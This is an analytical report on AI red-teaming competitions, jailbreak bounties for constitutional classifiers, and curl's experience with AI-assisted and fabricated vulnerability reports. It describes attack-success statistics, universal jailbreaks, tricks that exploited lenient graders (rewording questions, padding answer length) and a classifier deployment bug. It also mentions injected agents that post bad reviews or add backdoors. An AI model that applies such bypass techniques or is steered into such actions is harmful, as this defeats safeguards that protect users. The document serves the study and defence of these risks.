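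### Near-copies, prizes and a few prolific participants

Dziemian and colleagues searched their benchmark for near-copies that exact matching misses by converting the successful attacks into numerical representations of their meaning and linking those that were very similar. The largest group contained 63 attacks that one participant had written from the same template, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. For a developer, these attacks arguably amount to a single discovery, along with evidence of how widely it applies.

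Similarity matching has its own errors, because attacks with mostly the same wording can exploit different weaknesses, and attacks with no wording in common can exploit the same one. It also needs a threshold. Dziemian and colleagues used a similarity of 0.8, while Zou and colleagues required more than 0.9 for the same purpose.

Prize rules encourage this kind of reuse. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, a second attack on the same model in the same scenario earned nothing, however original it was. A participant who adapted a successful template to another scenario could score again, up to 968 times across all the models and scenarios. The rule stops people from submitting many variations on one easy success, but organisers also learn less about the different ways a particular agent can fail.

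Half of the Challenge's prize money, $86,000, went to the participants with the most breaks, with ties decided by speed. Another $45,000 went into pools that were divided equally among the counted breaks. If a $15,000 pool was divided among 3,000 breaks, each earned $5, however weak or strong the model was. A participant who wanted to earn money quickly would therefore start with the weak models. To counter this incentive, Gray Swan offered $300 to the first person to break a given model in all of a week's scenarios. It also set aside $10,000 for examples of agents refusing harmless requests, which a contest that pays only for breaks would not collect.

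In the later Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, against an average of about 21,000 per model. This is consistent with people giving up on hard targets, but the average is only a rough guide because some models joined late or had technical problems.

Scoring rules also affect how participants behave. Nasr and colleagues gave each successful attack 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and paid $200 for the shortest one on each challenge. They wanted participants to keep innovating, since a rival could take the $200 by finding a shorter attack. Real attackers, however, rarely need to be brief. GSMA, the mobile industry body, breaks ties in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* in favour of the participant with the higher share of successful submissions. This gives participants a mild reason to test an attack before they submit it,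 without a penalty for failure.

In the Arena, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. Nasr and colleagues warn that the vast majority of attacks in an open contest may come from inexperienced participants or people who spam the submission button.

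An open competition is therefore partly a way to find a few dozen skilled people whom nobody could have picked in advance, and its results depend on whether those people enter. The Challenge's organisers seem to have seen it this way, since they offered the ten participants with the most breaks fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute.

### What a success count says about risk

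One verified success proves that a failure is possible, and competitions are very good at producing such successes. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, helped to analyse the Arena's data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests show what dedicated adversaries can find when models already resist known attacks. Nasr and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They compared people with an automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while the participants collectively broke all of them. The standard set of fixed attacks had broken none.

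The number of successes is much harder to interpret. In the Arena, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so doubling the attempts would have roughly doubled the count without any change in the models. Dividing by attempts corrects for this, but not for differences in who took part and what they were trying to do. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, one model failed in 9.3% of submissions without any defence and in 23.8% with a filter meant to block attacks. The filter is unlikely to have made the model weaker. More skilled people may have attacked the defended version, or winners may have submitted shorter and shorter successful attacks to collect the $200.

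Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single round of attack. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers also asked companies to turn off the extra filters that normally protect their models. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers about as skilled and persistent as the participants. A criminal group could spend more than three weeks, use automated search and build up an attack over several exchanges. So the rates could be too high or too low as estimates of real risk.

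Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate for coding agents may be lower because they based the coding scenarios on transcripts of real work. If so, more artificial scenarios make agents look more vulnerable than they are. Every successful attack also counts equally, whether the agent posts a bad review or adds a backdoor to a company's software.

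Competition results are more useful for comparing models, particularly when researchers run the same attacks on all of them. When Dziemian and colleagues did this with their 2,679 successful attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, failed 53% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the competition, failed 45% of the time and was no longer last. The ranking was broadly the same, but exact positions changed. The results also depend on which models the attacks originally beat. Only 44 of the attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are.

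Gray Swan now does this kind of testing continuously. It says its first competition, in autumn 2024, drew 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts. By November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 competitions and 8.5 million conversations, which supply attacks for testing new models. The tracker reports the chance that a model's safeguards fail in a single attempt, so models can be compared on the same basis. For requests about chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts would be about 76%.

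Stored attacks also go out of date as developers train against them, so organisers need people to find new ones. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with a contest for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports prize money of $300,000, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the pool the largest ever.

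## Software bug bounties and human triage

Unlike the organisers of a jailbreak contest, a company that runs a bug bounty for ordinary software can't define success in advance, because contributors look for faults that its developers never thought of. Somebody has to decide whether each reported fault is real and whether it puts users at risk. The fullest public record of this work comes from curl, which publishes most reports after closing them, including many that were wrong. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about them for years.

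### From report to payment

Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) asks contributors to begin with a few sentences, in their own words, on what the problem is and what harm it does, and then to provide a reproducer, or proof of concept, ideally as a script. The security team runs it and decides whether the behaviour is a security problem. If it is, they grade its severity as low, medium, high or critical. Somebody writes a fix, turns the reproducer into a permanent test and works out which released versions contain the flaw. The project then publishes an advisory under a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

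While curl had a bounty, it paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier. For years the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that HackerOne administers, supplied the money and handled the payments, but only curl's own team decided what counted as a vulnerability.

A flaw in curl that an Anthropic researcher reported on 15 September 2026 shows how quickly the later steps can go. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl use memory it had already released and, in the worst case, run the attacker's code. The report included a packaged environment that reproduced the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. Rating its severity took more thought. The attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular memory layout, which differs between systems, so an attempt would most likely cause a crash. Stenberg's *A UAF turned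 RCE* gives this as the reason for rating the flaw high rather than critical. It was still curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and the team brought the next release forward by two weeks to 14 October.

| Step | What a computer can do | What a person still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Check that the functions it names exist | Whether the documentation already warns about the behaviour |
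| Reproduction | Run the reproducer and detect the crash or wrong result | Whether anybody would use the software that way |
| Severity | Very little | Who could exploit the bug, and what they would need first |
| Fix | Run all the tests and confirm that the reproducer now fails | Whether the fix is the right one and covers similar mistakes |
| Advisory | Run the reproducer on old versions to find the first affected one | Whether the description is accurate and clear |

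Language models have made some of these steps much easier. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that creating a good reproducer used to be a very complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". The same post says that AI is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters.

### When a bug is a security problem

In March 2022 a contributor reported that a malicious server could hang up in the middle of a message and leave curl trying to read from the dead connection forever, keeping the processor busy. A computer could easily have confirmed the bug, but Stenberg decided that it was not a vulnerability. Any server can already make a transfer last forever by sending nothing, so the bug seriously affected only applications that had set no time limit, which were exposed to endless transfers anyway. The reporter reasonably objected that a stalled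 transfer doesn't normally keep the processor busy. Stenberg replied that a very fast transfer can load the processor just as heavily until it finishes, but the reporter did not accept the decision.

To judge this, Stenberg had to compare the harm the bug could cause with the harm users already risk when curl works as designed. A test can't make this comparison, because it depends on what applications do with curl and what their authors should have expected.

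In a later case, curl's check of a website's security certificate wrongly accepted a match if the site's name began with a dot. The developers fixed this on 8 December 2025 and added tests. The team called the severity "lower than LOW" and issued no CVE number because an attack was so unlikely. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so a victim would have to set one up by hand, and an attacker would then have to impersonate that site, probably from inside the victim's own network.

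The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. As Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE contacted curl in February, May and June 2026, received essentially the same explanation each time, and then agreed with it. By then the bug had been gone for more than six months, and the dispute was only about how to label it.

Labeling a curl bug a vulnerability matters because people all over the world act on the label. Stenberg estimates that curl has around thirty billion installations, and each new CVE prompts many security teams to check and update their systems. Reporters do none of this work, and a confirmed vulnerability brings them credit. For years it also brought them money, so they have had good reasons to argue for the more serious label. curl's team has a reason to resist, since every confirmed flaw means more work, and the appeal to MITRE is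 a useful check on that.

### Fabricated reports and failed remedies

curl opened its bounty in April 2019, after several half-hearted attempts. There were always "luck seekers" who searched the code for suspicious patterns and sent in whatever they found, but their reports were easy to recognise and took little time. By the time the bounty closed on 31 January 2026, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

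The first effect of language models was to make bad reports harder to dismiss. In December 2023 a contributor with a decent record on HackerOne reported a memory error in curl's WebSocket code, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error and asked where it was. The contributor gave a series of invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. Reviewing a report therefore took more work, and the share of valid reports would soon fall.

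In May 2025 another contributor claimed to have found a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. The report included a proof of concept, a description of the test environment and output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said in the talk Brockmeier covered that the report had wasted far too much time. A search of the source code would have exposed it in a second, but the next fabricator could get past that check by naming a real function. Running the proof of concept in a clean environment is a much stronger check, because the contributor's code then has to produce an observable effect.

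As the confirmed rate fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, Stenberg tried three remedies, which mostly failed for ordinary human reasons:

- A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it.
- Banned users could open a new account the next day.
- Public shaming put some people off, but too few.

Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, and that reporters labeled every bug critical because the top reward was $10,000. According to HackerOne's figures, however, reports to curl rose sharply over the four quarters before the closure, while reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Since all of these programs paid bounties, bounties alone cannot explain why only curl had a surge. They may have been a necessary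 cause, combined with curl's fame or its published reports, but Stenberg left the question open.

Stenberg also suggested that contributors had found all the easy flaws in the first five years, but the next few months made that look unlikely.

### Why the reports improved

When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but a few weeks later he wrote that the flood of reports had largely stopped. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. On GitHub, the team could not publish rejected reports, label the AI-generated ones or discuss a report out of the reporter's sight.

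Then both the volume and the quality of reports rose. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg described receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, with 15–16% of them confirmed.

| Period | Reward | Platform | Volume | Confirmed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half of 2025's | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Sharply higher | Below 5% |
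| February 2026 | None | GitHub | Lower, after a few weeks | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | None | HackerOne | About twice 2025's | 15–16% |

The end of the reward can't by itself explain the higher confirmation rate. In 2025, fewer than 5 of every 100 reports to curl were confirmed as vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, curl received about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 31 of them were confirmed. If the only change had been that people seeking the reward left, the rate would have risen because there were fewer bad reports. Instead, the number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose at least sixfold, even though finders were no longer paid.

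The platform is an even less likely explanation, because curl was on HackerOne both when report quality was at its worst and when it recovered. At most, the month on GitHub stopped some careless contributors from reporting because they never learned where to send their reports next.

Better AI tools are the explanation that best fits the evidence. When somebody on social media asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By then, almost every report showed signs of AI, and different people were sending in very detailed duplicates of each other's findings, as one would expect if they were running similar tools. Developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Ruby, which had been paying bounties in 2025, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. curl's own developers were also getting more out of such tools. According to heise online's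 *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026.

The claim that "we changed nothing" overlooks that curl had just stopped paying for reports. The tools explain why there were more good reports, but not what happened to the contributors who used to send fabrications. Some may have left when the payments ended, while others may have bought access to a better model. The reward, the platform and the tools all changed within about two months, so curl's figures can't be used to separate their effects.

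### A holiday and a public queue

After the improvement, curl's problem was overload rather than noise. The 24 June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and the developers added fewer new features than they had wanted because reports took so much of their time.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced that anything found that month, even an emergency, would have to wait until 3 August unless the finder had a paid support contract. Because the project was authorized to issue its own CVE numbers, it had a duty to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours, and Stenberg accepted that someone else might have to step in.

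During the quiet month, one report arrived at Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. No worried company bought a support contract. The developers caught up on neglected work and recovered some enthusiasm for the project. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg admits that nobody could yet say whether attackers had gained from the gap. One quiet month is weak evidence about safety, since people who exploit a flaw don't announce it.

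The pause did not reduce the number of incoming reports. About ten a day were arriving in late October, according to the 24 October 2026 issue of Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*. The team decided that from 26 October contributors should file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) describes this as a survival strategy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity, so the change made most of the queue public.

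A report now starts with a label that marks it for assessment, and anybody can comment before a maintainer changes the label to low, medium or "none". Outsiders can also help write the fix and the advisory, and challenge a verdict they think is wrong. Stenberg expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it. However, attackers can read about minor flaws some weeks before users get the fix. The policy also relies on reporters to recognise a serious flaw and keep it private. Stenberg considers this a small risk because researchers almost never understate what they have found, which is plausible given seven years of reports labelled critical.

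curl could not simply drop all low-severity flaws. As the dotted-name case showed, a reporter can appeal, and MITRE may side with the reporter if the flaw is real.

### Two hundred tests and a limit of two

In January 2026, when the fabricated reports were at their worst, other projects were also complaining about bad AI-written code changes. Stenberg said curl did not have this problem. Every proposed change, or *pull request*, first had to pass about 200 automatic jobs that built the program in different configurations, ran its tests and scanned the code, so no person needed to look at a change that failed.

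Vulnerability reports can't be put through the same gate. A code change must pass the existing tests, which define in advance what the software should do. A vulnerability report is a claim that the software does something wrong that no test covers. The nearest equivalent is to require a reproducer, but that establishes only that the behaviour occurs, not that it is wrong.

The gate for code changes also had a limit. By October, contributors were sending many more changes made with AI. Some were poor, and they often came with long machine-written explanations. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand their own submissions. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

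The 200 jobs had probably both caught code that didn't work and discouraged people who lacked the skill or patience to get a change through. An AI agent can keep revising its code until the jobs pass, so they discourage fewer of these people, even if they catch just as many faults as before. Human reviewers still have to judge whether the change is worth having and whether its author can answer questions about it. The cap limits how much of that work any one person can create, regardless of the quality of their code.

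### Forty-five findings in one email

Because Anthropic had found the serious flaw in September, curl joined the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the curl team received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The disclosure also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside for later.

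Most findings in crowdsourced programs come from strangers of unknown skill, but Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the curl team's verdicts on findings from one of the leading AI companies. Each finding came with a reproducer, and many came with a suggested fix, so they show how far a well-equipped contributor can get without the maintainers' judgement.

| Verdict of curl's team | Findings | Share |
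| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real fault, but only five were vulnerabilities. If curl had still been paying its old minimum of $500, and had paid it automatically for every finding that pointed to a real fault, it would have paid out $20,500, of which $2,500 was for vulnerabilities.

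The only completely wrong finding suggested replacing correct code with code that contained the vulnerability it warned about. More often, the developers found the suggested fixes incomplete and had to read a long report and write their own fixes. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published the results.

Some of the gap between 91% and 11% arose because curl had recently tightened its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now files far-fetched cases as bugs. A year earlier, it might have confirmed more of the 45. The change also means that the 11% is not directly comparable with April's 15–16%. But the share of ordinary bugs was nearly double the 43% in curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026, and Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but far too readily labeled as vulnerabilities. Many described combinations of options that no user had ever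 tried. If the scanner keeps sending such trivial findings, curl may leave the program.

The same service found curl's most serious flaw in three years. A maintainer who stopped reading after the first 40 disappointing reports would save a lot of time but might miss a report of a flaw that serious.

### Why Google and curl disagree

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty for new submissions in spring 2026. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% to support fixing them. In a statement reported by CSO Online (2026), HackerOne said that AI-assisted research was "expanding vulnerability discovery across the ecosystem", and that the balance between finding flaws and fixing them had to change. HackerOne was describing overload, because the fund still paid mostly for discovery while discoveries were becoming plentiful.

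The pause also affected projects that had not asked for it. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* reports that the project had taken part since 2016 and had to stop paying bounties because it lost its funding. Node was one of the programs in HackerOne's comparison that had no flood in 2025. curl would presumably have lost its funding at the same time if it had not already closed its bounty.

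Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in 2022, covers projects such as the programming language Go and pays between $100 and $31,337. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as a badly protected code repository. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and pointed contributors to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements to the code (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

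Three weeks later, Stenberg wrote that fabricated reports to curl had been "practically gone" since the spring. Both accounts can be true, probably mainly because the two sides define a valid report differently. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recounts that Google had complained in March about two kinds of submission. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, but in code that never runs or where the mistake had little effect on security. curl's maintainers would file the second kind as ordinary bugs, fix them and be fairly glad of the reports, but a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities has to turn them down.

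By that stricter measure, most of curl's reports were also invalid. Even in April, when Stenberg was praising their quality, about 85% were not confirmed vulnerabilities. The figure for the Anthropic scan was 89%, and Google's October statement could describe either set.

Money may explain some of the remaining difference. Google was still offering up to $31,337 when it froze the program, while curl was offering nothing, so a contributor who thought a report had a 1% chance of being valid had a financial reason to send it to Google. Google's statement was also specifically about automated submissions, whereas Stenberg was describing everything curl received. Google did not include the number of submissions or the split between invented and trivial flaws in its statement, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

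Google had already tried to save the program. In March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), it began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for finding crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. It also dropped some of the rewards for less important flaws. Six months later it closed the program anyway. Perhaps contributors ignored the rules, or perhaps AI had made the required proof easy to produce for bugs that didn't matter. The second explanation would fit what happened at curl.

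Google still pays bounties for Chrome and Android bugs, but it no longer pays for long write-ups. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as saying that AI has made these effortless to produce and that its own tools can now explain bugs and suggest fixes. Google now prefers a short report with a reproducer and whatever else reviewers need to validate the bug and pass it to the right team. It paid out a record $17.1 million across its bounty programs in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, despite cutting some individual rewards.

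Google may be overloaded as well. Keverenge reports that GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, claims Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found inside and outside the company. GrapheneOS also claims that this is affecting how Google handles Android fixes. But GrapheneOS is an outsider, and Google's own statement mentions only invalid reports.

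### Are vulnerability reports still special?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Go at Google, concludes from all this that vulnerability reports no longer deserve special treatment. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) starts from the old open-source rule that maintainers may ignore ordinary bug reports and suggestions but owe a security researcher a quick answer, an investigation and public credit. They owe these because the researcher gives them two scarce things, an insight they lacked and secrecy while they prepare a fix.

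Valsorda argues that neither is scarce any longer. Language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them as easily as outsiders can. Attackers can run them too, so keeping a report secret protects users much less than it did. The hard part of handling reports is now "assessing which ones are real". Strangers can't help much with that because maintainers have no reason to trust their assessments. Maintainers might as well read their own model's output as reports from other people's models. Valsorda had thought that curl's July pause went too far, but while writing the essay could find no argument that answering reports was the best use of a maintainer's time.

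curl's October policy accepts part of this. If anybody with a good model can find a minor flaw, hiding the report for a few weeks gains little, and discussing it in public may bring help.

Stenberg rejects the further step in a post on "ignoring the slop", although the post answers critics of AI and does not mention Valsorda. Stenberg argues that reports made with AI are usually accurate, and that a project that ignores a real vulnerability betrays its users, whatever tool found it. Some of curl's developers also sell support contracts that oblige them to deliver secure releases. Valsorda could reply that maintainers who run their own models would find the same flaws without taking outside reports. curl's experience so far is evidence against this, because its developers had been using several AI tools for months and the high-severity flaw was still reported by an outsider. However, that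 outsider was Anthropic, a company that the team knew and that has exceptional models. Valsorda makes an exception for reporters whom the maintainers already trust, so the case supports listening to a few proven sources more than it supports reading everything that strangers send.

The claim that strangers can't help with assessment seems too strong, because a maintainer can run a stranger's reproducer somewhere safe without trusting its author. Running it settles whether the behaviour is real, which is the question Valsorda calls the bottleneck. By late 2026, that was no longer curl's main difficulty. The team spent its time deciding which real bugs were vulnerabilities, and then fixing them. A stranger's opinion on whether a bug is a vulnerability is worth much less, particularly if the stranger wants the credit.

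Valsorda wants maintainers to focus on triage, fast fixes and prevention, and suggests running language models automatically on every code change. curl already uses AI tools to review pull requests, and a flaw caught at that stage never reaches users or needs an advisory. Someone still has to read the warnings, though, and if the proportions matched those in the Anthropic scan, eight out of nine warnings would not be about vulnerabilities.

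## Bounties for unsafe AI behaviour

When curl's developers doubt a report, they can run the reproducer and see whether the program misbehaves. Companies that pay for reports of unsafe AI behaviour often can't confirm them this way, because a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Harm is also a matter of degree. An answer about a chemical weapon can contain anything from encyclopaedia facts to usable instructions, and the developer usually decides how much detail counts as unsafe. The developer also pays the reward and has an interest in defending its product.

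In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack would then take, and how easily others could find the method. In one worked example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw, but it would have had a serious score if the model had found the flaw before any other tool could. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a reviewer can't grade the jailbreak from the transcript alone.

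In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of a safeguard bypass in Claude Fable 5. The government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers could get past its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic may well have been right about the severity, but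 it was not a neutral judge because its main product was offline.

Outsiders often can't check these verdicts. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. People without the company's logs can't easily confirm where the outputs came from.

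### One method for ten questions

Anthropic's main way of making such claims checkable is a fixed list of forbidden questions. The company used it to test its constitutional classifiers, AI systems that screen what users send and what the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test, a bounty that ran for about two months. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part. Each received the same ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions the method got the model to answer.

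A model graded participants' answers against a rubric. Sharma and colleagues created the rubric by having a version of the tested model without safeguards answer each question, then listing the key pieces of information in its answers. The grader counted how many of these each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the version without safeguards. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

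This means a weapons expert doesn't have to judge every answer, but the rubric measures how similar an answer is to the unrestricted model's, not how dangerous it is. An answer earns points for including the same harmless background as the unrestricted model's answer, but none for dangerous details that the unrestricted model left out.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five. They estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys about the hours worked.

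The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. Some contributors reworded a question until it was nearly harmless. Others got the model to write very long answers, which earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unrestricted model's. The bounty therefore overpaid for some reports, but the lenient grading also strengthens its negative result, because no universal jailbreak was found even under that standard.

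Two other details weaken that result. The classifiers in this test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too strict for a real product. One report also seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. They blamed the deployment and didn't count the report against the classifiers, which is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker could exploit a flaw in either part.

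The result also depends on which questions are asked. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. With ten easy questions, participants could have found a universal jailbreak against the same safeguards.

### When is it still the same method?

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons arranged as levels. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total. On the third day the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed all eight levels, all of them in the last two days.

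An automatic grader decided whether each answer passed. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome in a rerun, which is a small problem for a model judge.

A fixed list of questions makes it easy to count answers, but people still had to decide how much a contributor could edit a prompt before it became a different method. Anthropic judged one of the four winners' jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because the participant had put parts of the answer into the last prompt and had changed the method considerably for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the other two winners as using multiple individual jailbreaks. Anthropic paid all four winners, $55,000 in total.

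OpenAI avoids this question by requiring a single prompt. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt cleared all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. The following year's list for GPT-5.5 had five questions. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of clearing each question would clear all ten 11% of the time and all five 33% of the time.

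All these rules exclude narrow jailbreaks, or pay much less for them. Sharma and colleagues justify this by saying they most want to stop people without expertise, who would need reliable, detailed help at many steps and couldn't spot a wrong answer. But an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer. By June 2026 Anthropic was worried about such experts too. It wrote that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions might no longer be enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research. A test that requires success on every question is therefore a poor measure of the risk from such experts.

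### What it means when nobody wins

Anthropic continued with invited participants and larger rewards, up to $25,000 in a May 2025 bounty (Anthropic, 2025) and up to $35,000 in later rounds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares several generations of classifiers by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attack methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the count for the final system.

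| Classifier system | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of the chat | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate comes from a single discovery. At the rate of the two systems above it, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none almost half the time. The bounty therefore gives little evidence that the final system is harder to break than those two. It gives better evidence that the three newer systems together improve on the old one, although the questions and rewards also changed over the same period.

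A bounty that nobody wins is weak evidence that experts would fail. No participant found a jailbreak that got the system with a lightweight screen to answer all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty on Fable 5's protections against hacking drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single requests in a few hours and extended it to some tasks with several steps in about two days, but did not get the model to complete a long attack. The institute warned against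 treating the time it took as a measure of robustness.

The payment may be part of the reason. The only method that got answers to all the questions despite the single classifier took 100 hours to find. If a skilled person expects a one-in-ten chance of winning $25,000 for that much work, the average pay is $25 an hour, and most people who try will get nothing. Smaller payments for partial success help, but Anthropic reduced these in later rounds to encourage people to look for universal methods.

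Anthropic also made the standard clearer by giving participants earlier questions with their rubrics, and it replaced four of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the submissions. They also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the unrestricted model's detail, to encourage contributors to go beyond the pass mark.

### How many runs show that something happens half the time?

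OpenAI requires an attack on a user's agent to work at least half the time, but doesn't say how many runs it takes to show this. Suppose reviewers run an attack 20 times and accept it if it works at least 10 times. An attack that works exactly half the time would fail this test 41% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would pass it 24% of the time.

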